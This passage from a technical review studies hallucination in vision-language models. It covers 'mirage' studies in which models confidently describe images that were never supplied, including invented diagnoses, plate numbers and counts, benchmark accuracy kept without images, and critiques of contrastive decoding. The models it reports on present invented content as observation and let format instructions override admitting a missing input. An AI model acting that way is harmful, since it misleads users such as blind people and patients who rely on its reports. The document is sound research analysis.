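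This is good evidence that the balance of attention in these heads affects how often LLaVA invents objects, but not that a bad balance was the original fault. In the kitchen example, "fridge" scores higher because the kettle is mostly out of frame. If the model gave the image twice the influence, by squaring the figures for fit, "kettle" would score higher, by 0.60 to 0.50, even though the visual evidence was still weak. Strengthening the image's influence can therefore correct an error that began in the encoder, the connector or the photograph itself. Making the same change to 20 other heads would at least show whether the choice of heads matters.

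Forcing attention towards the image can also damage the writing. Zohrabi and colleagues found that several such methods made captions repetitive or ungrammatical, which they attribute to pushing the model into states that did not occur in training. Sun, Li and colleagues report that their own method improved general ability, but in the same comparison an earlier method that also adjusts selected attention heads lowered LLaVA's score from 27.6 to 23.5.

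## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

If a blind user's photograph fails to upload, a captioning model may be asked to describe a picture that isn't there. It should reply that the picture is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often describe one anyway, and calls such an imaginary picture a mirage. When the researchers asked for the number on a licence plate without attaching a photograph, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. For a missing photograph of a crowd, it gave a count of ninety-eight people. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. Both listed anatomical features in support.

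### Two hundred questions and no pictures

The Phantom-0 test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent the questions without images or further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. It averaged over 60% for the models in the study, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

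This scoring is rough. A response that declines to give medical advice without mentioning the image counts as a mirage, but a detailed description of an imaginary X-ray doesn't count if it expresses any doubt.

Telling the models to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate of invented descriptions to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Developers often add such instructions because they improve answers when there is an image. Falsely stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Both additions imply that an image is present, which probably makes the models less likely to reply that none is attached.

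These figures come from the interfaces that developers use to build models into their own software. The companies' chat apps pointed out the missing image more often, unless the user claimed to have attached one. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards, which an outside developer's app for blind users might lack.

### Imaginary scans that show disease

To find out what the models invent, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and a final diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image: skin moles, electrocardiograms, brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. Every prompt falsely said that an image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

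Asadi and colleagues call this a bias towards disease, but they need to compare it with real images of the same kind, not with healthy people. Doctors order most scans and slides because they suspect something. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, add that images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy. The model may therefore roughly reproduce the mix of diagnoses in its training data. The result is no less harmful to someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload. False reassurance, such as GPT-5's report of no acute abnormality on a missing chest X-ray, could be worse.

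### Passing vision tests without images

Developers use standard question sets to show how well their models see. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six of these tests with and without the images or videos, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%.

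The ratio gives models credit for lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 75% right with the scans would keep two thirds of its score by tossing a coin. Subtracting the accuracy expected from chance, $c$, from both figures gives a fairer measure:

$$\text{share kept above chance} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}$$

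The table shows the results of both formulas for three multiple-choice tests for which Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct answers. The value of $c$ is 20% for the first two, which have five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
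| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

By the paper's own figures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained another 36.7 points with them. This contradicts the paper's strongest claim, that in every case the models scored more without images than the images then added. However, GPT-5.1 did keep about half of its above-chance accuracy without images on all three tests, even though MMMU-Pro was meant to exclude questions that text-only models could answer.

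A model can get such questions right because some diseases are common, the wrong options are implausible, or the questions were in its training data. The prompts also named the test, and naming it was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the two tests where the researchers checked this.

Asadi and colleagues tested how far such cues could take a model by training one without vision. They trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%, though the radiologists had presumably not trained on the test's questions and answers. The result shows that many ReXVQA answers can be inferred from the wording alone, so a high score is poor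 evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

B-Clean, a proposed remedy for existing tests, drops every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each test in the table. B-Clean removes too much, because lucky guesses alone would eliminate many good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions ($1 - 0.8^3$).

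The remaining questions are also skewed against the models. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model guessed wrong, so their wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned tests only for ranking the models that took part in the cleaning.

### Why asking for a guess lowers the score

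When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image "has been removed" and asked for its best guess, its accuracy without images fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of answering. When the prompt implies there is an image, the model behaves as if it had one and uses patterns in the test that people cannot detect by checking the questions by hand. When told the image is missing, it reasons more cautiously from the question alone. This could be right, but the instruction also asked the model to rely on its knowledge and to write down its reasons, and either request could have changed the answers. They also tried only one wording on one model. Either way, they are right that test makers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

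They also argue that mirages differ from hallucinations. In their terms, a model hallucinates when it adds false details to a real input, whereas in a mirage it invents the input and may still answer correctly. The distinction is useful to developers because a few lines of code can detect a missing attachment but not an invented object in a real image. It is less convincing as a claim about how models work. The drop in guessing scores doesn't support it, because that experiment compared two ways of answering without an image and included no hallucinations about real images.

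A mirage looks more like the extreme case of an invented object. With no image to counter the language prior, the model bases the whole description on what is probable given the request. The request also contains a false assumption, like the question about a logo on a baseball cap that wasn't in the photograph. In an intermediate case, the Princeton researchers found that a model could still predict an invented object when a plain grey image replaced the photograph.

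### Signs of a mirage when there is an image

A model that has an image could still answer from the question alone, and its answer might look the same as one based on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

No one can directly observe whether a model used an image, so the researchers compared each model's responses to the same questions with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model had said it needed the image when none was supplied, they labelled that response "non-mirage-like". They excluded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

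They then had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not. The two responses in each pair concern the same image and nearly the same question, so differences in topic can't explain the labels. A simple classifier given one response at a time labeled 72.2% of Ovis responses and 61.2% of Qwen responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 91.8% and 77.4%. In practice a monitor would have only one response, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

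The labels are the study's main weakness. If an X-ray shows no fracture and the model would have guessed "no fracture" without seeing the image, its answer counts as mirage-like even if it examined the X-ray carefully. The classifiers may therefore detect answers that are easy to guess rather than images that the model ignored. A more direct test would be to swap in an X-ray with a fracture and check whether the answer changes.

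Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder or the connector. This was inevitable, at least for the matched pairs, because the encoder processes the image without the question, so its output is the same for two wordings of a question about the same image.

The researchers hypothesize that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, and sometimes it answers from cues in the text without representing any picture. Their evidence is that the two kinds of response were easiest to tell apart on VQA-RAD, where the questions offer few cues. If they are right, removing cues from training data would not prevent the first kind. But they did not test whether altering the model's activations would change its answers.

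### OpenAI's test with the images removed

OpenAI had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Its researchers removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training that probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, including questions about images that had been removed, and rewarded responses that acknowledged this. The test was therefore very similar to some of the model's training tasks.

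The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) separates prompts with strict rules about the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. All the figures in the table are for versions that reason before answering.

| Model | August 2025 test | Strict output rules, December 2025 | Lenient output rules, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
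| o3 | 86.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to report a missing chart. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction over declining to answer, which accounts for the 35-point gap between its two scores. That conclusion doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules, or why the rules made no difference to GPT-5.1. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the scoring may have changed. The August report counted responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the December report describes a test of whether the model attempts an answer.

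Such differences also help explain why GPT-5's rate was 9% while the average in Asadi and colleagues' study was over 60%. Their questions covered 20 subjects instead of one, and they tested some models with little or no reasoning. They also counted as a mirage every response that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. Readers can therefore learn little from a mirage rate without knowing the prompt and the scoring rule.

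Evidence on later models is patchy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates the rate of deception in conversations that resemble ordinary use but gives no separate rate for missing images. Anthropic has tested its models on prompts that refer to missing material, such as attachments, though not all of it was images. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the material in 93.8% of cases, up from 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

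### Training models to decline

Ordinary training does little to prevent mirages, as Ahmed and colleagues show with a short calculation. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The best model that ignores images has an average penalty that exceeds the best possible one by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the answer to "Is there pneumonia?" is "no" for 90% of the X-rays in the training data, and the X-ray always settles the matter. A model that ignores the X-rays then has an extra penalty of only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. Training sets also rarely pair a question with a missing or wrong image, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one.

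The TIDE method has two stages. The first trains only the connector, with a penalty similar to CLIP's that pushes it to match the question more closely to the correct image than to four wrong ones. The second trains a small set of added weights in the decoder. It pairs each of 3,000 questions with the correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and one from a different field. The model learns to answer when it has the correct image and to decline in the other three cases.

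Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten open models, some more than once, for 15 training runs in total. They tested the models on 1,000 new questions. A language model judged each response against a caption of the image actually supplied, so a correct description of the wrong image did not count as a mirage. Mirage rates on the black and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards.

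The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL 7B over four runs that differed only in their random starting point.

| Image shown with the question | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from a different field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong images from the same field. Another patient's X-ray looks like the kind of picture the question is about, and only its details show that it is the wrong one. People also find these cases difficult, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such responses, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. The judge was also too strict. People agreed with only about 60% of the mirages it flagged, so the true mirage rates are probably lower both before and after training.

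The main drawback is that the models also refuse to answer questions about valid images. Across the four Qwen runs, the refusal rate on these questions ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused most often. The lowest mirage rate overall, 2.9%, came from a version of InternVL3 that refused 44.3% of valid images and whose accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training by making the first token of a refusal less probable. In one Qwen run, this cut refusals of valid images from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

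Nearly all the benefit seems to come from the second stage. After the first stage alone, Qwen's mirage rate rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a smaller test, the second stage alone brought it down to 6.1%, about as low as both stages together. The black and wrong images were necessary. Training only on valid images produced a mirage rate of 96.4%, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77.3%. Wrong images chosen at random worked as well as carefully selected ones.

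A separate program can also check whether an image suits the question before the model answers. The best filter matched TIDE's mirage rate for Qwen, at 6.0%, and refused slightly fewer valid images. But with the filter, Qwen answered 38.4% of questions about valid images correctly, compared with 45.4% after TIDE. Training also made the model less sensitive to the kind of instruction that misled GPT-5.2. Asking for a direct answer raised the original Qwen model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

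TIDE, a remedy for mirages, did not improve Qwen's score on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers about genuine images depend on what those images show. This gives some support to Asadi and colleagues' distinction between mirages and other visual errors.

Blurred photographs, which are common among blind users, also make the fully trained model refuse more often. Its refusal rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0% as the researchers blurred valid images. Refusing is right when a label is illegible, but less helpful when the user only wants to know whether the object is a bottle or a jar. A plain request to describe an image is less of a problem, because it makes no assumptions about the contents that a real photograph could contradict. The important case for captioning is therefore an empty input. TIDE worked best on this case, although the main tests used a black image rather than no image at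 all.

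## Contrastive decoding and why its gains misled

A degraded image can also help to correct captions. If a model still predicts "fridge" after noise has covered the kitchen photograph, the prediction probably comes from the language prior. Contrastive decoding subtracts such predictions while the model writes and needs no retraining. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, VCD, and reported large gains. Later studies traced most of these gains to two side effects of the method, which makes models answer "yes" more often and choose tokens less randomly.

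### Subtracting what the model predicts from a noisy image

A decoder first gives every token a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)}}{\sum_{v} e^{z(v)}}$$

Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

For each new token, VCD runs the model twice with the same prompt and the same caption so far, once on the real image and once on a copy covered in random noise. It combines the two logits as

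$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{image}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{noisy}}(w)$$

and converts the result into probabilities as usual. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Leng and colleagues used 1, so the score is twice the first logit minus the second.

The table applies this to the made-up kitchen figures for "a mug on a kitchen counter next to a". It covers the case where the noise hides everything, so the noisy run gives the same probabilities as the text alone.

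| Next word | Logit, real image | Logit, noisy image | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 50% | 41% |
| kettle | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 30% | 49% |
| sink | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 15% | 6% |
| lamp | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5% | 4% |

"Kettle" gains because the real image made it more probable than the noisy one did, and it overtakes "fridge". With $\alpha = 1$ and complete noise, the method in effect counts the visual evidence twice.

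Leng and colleagues supported the idea by showing a model a black banana and gradually adding noise to the image. As the noise increased, "black" became less probable and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models more likely to invent objects that are common in COCO or that often appear with a dining table.

The correction helps only if noise lowers the right word's logit more than the wrong word's. If a cupboard in the photograph looks like a fridge, hiding it with noise also lowers the logit of "fridge", so the subtraction makes "fridge" more probable.

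### Other ways to weaken the evidence

Two widely used variants keep the subtraction but change the second run. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but alters the prompt, for example by adding a prefix that tells the model it is "a confused objects detector". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) argues that such a prefix makes the model less certain how text and image fit together, so it relies more on which objects usually occur together.

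*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) introduced SID, which leaves the image and prompt unchanged. After an early decoder layer, it drops most of the image-patch vectors and keeps those that received the least attention. In one test with LLaVA-1.5, it kept 100 of 576. This is meant to leave the model with a little irrelevant visual information, because adding noise to the whole image may cause errors unrelated to invented objects.

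### The plausibility rule

Subtraction can promote absurd words. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% with the real kitchen photograph and 0.0001% with the noisy copy. With $\alpha = 1$, a token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the real photograph, divided by its probability with the noisy copy. That gives 1 for this token and 0.6 for "kettle", so the token would win despite its original probability of only 0.1%.

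To prevent this, VCD, ICD and SID all discard tokens that are too improbable given the real image. A token stays only if

$$p(w \mid \text{image, text}) \geq \beta \times \max_{v}\, p(v \mid \text{image, text})$$

and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. The rule makes no use of the noisy image, but it can improve results by itself. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give the example of a model asked whether a picture contains a cell phone. It gives "Yes" 8.8% and "No", the correct answer, 91.2%. Sampling would therefore produce the wrong answer in 8.8% of attempts. With the rule, the threshold is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, so "Yes" drops out and the model always answers "No", as it would with greedy decoding.

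If "Yes" and "No" are the only likely tokens, the rule removes the weaker one whenever its probability is below about 9.1%. When the model is less sure, both tokens remain and sampling can still pick either. The rule also leaves some randomness in captions. In the kitchen example with the kettle in plain view, it removes "sink" and "lamp" but not "fridge". This lowers sampling's error rate from 19% to about 14%, whereas greedy decoding would lower it to zero.

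### The original results

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with plain sampling. On the random version of POPE, a yes-or-no test of object presence, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. The largest gain across three models and three sources of photographs was 5.8 points. They also had GPT-4V grade answers about 24 images, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10.

The appendix already contained reasons for doubt. With greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the same version of POPE only from 87.1% to 88.5%. Recall rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, but precision fell from 97.3% to 91.8%. Greedy decoding without VCD had also come within a point of VCD with sampling. On another test, with questions about existence, number, position and colour, plain sampling scored 565 and VCD without the plausibility rule scored 577. Adding the rule raised VCD's score to 592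 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 635 at $\beta = 0.5$. These scores varied a good deal between runs, but tightening the rule apparently helped more than the subtraction.

### More "yes" answers

Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their first set of tests, so the plausibility rule could not help. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on two versions of POPE, one with photographs from COCO and one with photographs from the GQA dataset. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the questions concern absent objects.

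| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2% |
| COCO, random | Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy decoding | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy with VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35% |

VCD made "yes" answers more common on both the COCO and GQA questions. On the COCO questions, LLaVA had said "no" too often, so the change corrected more answers than it spoiled. On the GQA questions, the model already said "yes" too often, and accuracy fell. In both cases, the model said "yes" to more absent objects than before. VCD was meant to reduce invented objects, but on the COCO questions it almost quadrupled them while raising accuracy.

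The noisy run explains the shift. When LLaVA answered from the noisy images alone, its share of "yes" answers on the COCO questions fell from 39.2% to 28.2%, because the noise hid many of the objects. Subtracting a run that favours "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes". By the same calculation as in the table, noise also slightly reduced wrong "yes" answers, from about 2.1% to 1.5%. For these questions, at least, the noisy image did not produce the errors that VCD is supposed to subtract. The black banana may still be a fair example of how noise affects descriptions, since asking what colour a banana is tests something different from asking whether one is present.

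### Sham remedies

Yin and colleagues tested whether POPE scores can improve without better vision by trying changes that could not improve vision. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. Another changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The table gives accuracy on the COCO random questions with greedy decoding.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen-VL 7B |
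|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| SID | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Prompt that asks for "yes" | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

Changing close cases to "yes" beat both real methods on every model. VCD may work differently from the sham remedies, but their equal scores mean this test cannot distinguish them.

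A third sham remedy applied the plausibility rule to ordinary sampling, without subtraction. On the COCO random questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD with sampling reached 87.8%. On the adversarial questions, the rule alone scored 81.8%, VCD 81.1% and greedy decoding 83.6%. ICD and the rule alone had identical accuracy on all three COCO versions, so ICD's disturbed prompt did not improve accuracy there.

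Yin and colleagues say that the rule accounts for nearly all of the gains from contrastive decoding. That fits the results for ICD and for many of the harder questions, but on the COCO random questions the rule accounted for less than half of VCD's gain. The rest came with a rise in "yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%. The rule also closed only about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, so "reduces to greedy search" overstates its effect at $\beta = 0.1$.

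### Following the correction through the decoder

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues looked for the reason inside LLaVA-1.5 7B. They asked it 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs and examined its "yes" answers, of which about 3,450 were right and about 260 were wrong.

For each question, they took the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", first with the real image and then with the disturbed input. The first result minus the second, $\Delta$, is what contrastive decoding adds to the model's preference for "yes" when $\alpha = 1$. A useful correction would be lower for absent objects than for present ones. The AUC in the table (the same measure as the AUROC used for PAS) shows how reliably $\Delta$ separates the two in this direction, with 0.5 meaning chance.

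| Method | AUC | Average $\Delta$, absent objects | Average $\Delta$, present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's correction barely distinguished absent objects from present ones, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The test could have detected a useful correction, since one that the researchers built from the model's own internal information had an AUC of about 0.89.

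Information about whether an object is present appears early in the model. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to detect the object's presence from the model's activations, and by layer 8 of 32 its AUC was 0.958. VCD's correction stayed close to zero through layer 12 and peaked at layer 19, and later layers removed most of it. As the researchers acknowledge, the timing alone proves little, because a late correction could still use early information. But the correction's AUC was low at every depth, which shows that it does not use this information.

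They suggest that the information cancels out because both runs contain it. This is convincing for ICD, whose second run receives the intact image and still had an AUC of 0.940 for object presence. It is less convincing for VCD and SID, whose second runs had lost much of the information, with AUCs of only 0.777 and 0.799.

The most practical control added the same number to the preference for "yes" on every question, regardless of the image. The best number raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%. SID reached 85.9%, and VCD and ICD 85.0%. The researchers chose the number on the same questions they scored, which gives it a slight advantage. But replacing VCD's corrections with their average also raised VCD's accuracy, to 86.5%, so varying the corrections from question to question had lowered it.

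The verdict on SID should be less sweeping because its correction favoured present objects over absent ones by an average of 1.5. This difference could help if something removed the general push towards "yes", but Bendre and colleagues did not try subtracting a fixed number from the correction.

### Captions and greedy decoding

Captions are the more important test, because a tendency to say "yes" cannot improve them. Yin and colleagues measured CHAIR, the rate of invented COCO objects, using greedy decoding for every caption. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% without either method to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID.

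Bendre and colleagues asked three models for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of captions with an invented object, and the second is the share of all mentioned objects that were invented. VCD and SID used sampling with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% / 17.3% | 31.2% / 10.4% | 33.5% / 9.1% |
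| VCD | 57.2% / 17.4% | 28.8% / 8.9% | 33.5% / 9.5% |
| SID | 51.8% / 15.0% | 29.6% / 9.9% | 33.2% / 9.3% |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% / 16.3% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 29.7% / 8.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% / 13.9% | 22.8% / 7.3% | 29.4% / 8.1% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rates on all three models, and it needs only one run per token. VCD includes the plausibility rule but did worse than the rule alone on all three models. On Qwen2.5-VL, adding the subtraction undid more than two thirds of the rule's benefit. SID did 1.6 points better than the rule alone on LLaVA, but with only 500 photographs, that difference could be due to chance.

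Captions written with the rule still differed from greedy ones. Bendre and colleagues measured what share of the distinct tokens in two LLaVA responses appeared in both. Responses written with the rule at $\beta = 0.1$ shared 41% with greedy responses and 31% with sampled ones. The rule probably helps because it removes unlikely words that sampling would sometimes pick, even when it leaves several likely ones to choose from.

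The researchers also replaced the correction with random numbers that had the same average and spread. With VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions then contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% under the real correction. With SID, the figures were 51.5% for the random numbers and 51.8% for the real correction. The random numbers matched to VCD were small, typically within about 0.4 of their average, so using them was close to sampling with the plausibility rule alone. The result therefore shows that VCD's correction was worse than almost no correction, but it isn't evidence that adding noise helps.

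VCD raised the logits of 66.5% of the invented objects that LLaVA named in its captions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out invented objects that VCD kept out of the captions. Counting objects among the ten most probable tokens at each step avoids this problem. By that count, VCD raised the logits of 49.7% of invented objects and 53.3% of real ones. The figures for SID were 38.8% and 58.7%, which is the intended pattern, though it was clear only on LLaVA.

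### Replies and later variants

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept that the usual tests mislead but argue that some versions of contrastive decoding do favour real objects. They gave models 2,000 COCO photographs, each with a list of five objects, only one of which was in the picture. They removed the plausibility rule and checked whether the correction raised the real object's logit more than it raised the logits of the four absent objects on average.

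They included a fourth method, AvisC, from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024). AvisC's second run keeps only the image patches that receive unusually high attention, while SID keeps those that receive little. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | Questions where the correction favours the real object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% |
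| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% |

VCD failed this test too, and tripling $\alpha$ lowered its accuracy to 63.3%. AvisC's accuracy rose to 87.2% at the higher setting. AvisC also passed a check on POPE for a habit of answering "yes". It answered "yes" for more of the present objects than sampling did (76.0% against 74.4%) and for fewer of the absent ones (7.0% against 8.1%).

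All of these comparisons use sampling as the baseline, so they don't answer Yin and colleagues' main objection. A correction that merely doubled the differences between logits would favour the real object whenever the model already did, which would raise accuracy under sampling but change nothing under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding would also pass the "yes" check. In Yin and colleagues' COCO results, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised "yes" answers about present objects from 73% to 76% and lowered those about absent objects from 6% to 2%.

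AvisC's advantage also disappeared in full descriptions. On AMBER, 48.0% of its captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for sampling, 40.2% for ICD and 39.0% for SID. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the words AvisC opens a caption with. When they had the ordinary model continue from those words, the hallucination rate of its continuation rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

Some newer papers do compare their methods with stronger baselines. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compare each token's probability with and without the image and penalise tokens that the image does not support. On POPE's random questions, their method scored 89.0%, against 86.7% for beam search. On the adversarial questions, it scored 82.6%, against 83.6% for beam search, and its precision and recall imply that "yes" answers about absent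 objects rose from 9% to 17%. The method therefore fails Yin and colleagues' check. The difference in token probability with and without the image also only weakly predicted invented words in captions, with an AUC of 0.588 on 50 COCO photographs.

*Self-Introspective Decoding* reports that SID scored 83.2% on POPE's adversarial questions, compared with 79.1% for greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues found the reverse on COCO, where SID scored 82.3% and greedy decoding 83.6%. The two greedy scores for LLaVA-1.5 differ by more than SID changed the score in either report, so the set-ups must have differed in some way that affects the results. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its own decoding method kept its advantage over greedy decoding on both adversarial questions and CHAIR, but no outside group has yet run the sham-remedy tests on it.

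Other papers still use the old baseline. *SDCD* (2026), published after the first critique, reports that a new form of contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO random questions from 82.9% to 85.9%. Greedy decoding alone scored higher, at 87.1%, in tests by both Leng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues.

The case against VCD is strong for the models researchers have tested, but those are small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues used Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023. Bendre and colleagues added Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 for captions, but their layer-by-layer analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5 7B answering yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Nobody has yet traced the correction layer by layer while a model writes a caption, or compared AvisC's captions with greedy ones under the same conditions.

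## Retraining captioners and checking their captions

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses words while it writes. Developers can also retrain the model beforehand or check the finished caption against the image. Besides filtering training data or teaching a model to decline, they have tried tying words to regions of the image, training on pairs of better and worse captions, and searching the image for every object a caption names. The methods that remove the most invented objects from captions also remove real ones.

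### Tying words to regions of the image

Region grounding trains a model to link words to boxes in the image. A model that has to locate a fridge before naming it should be less likely to invent one. Several groups had reported that grounding reduced invented objects, but mainly on yes-or-no questions. Geigle and colleagues also tested it on free-form captions in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024).

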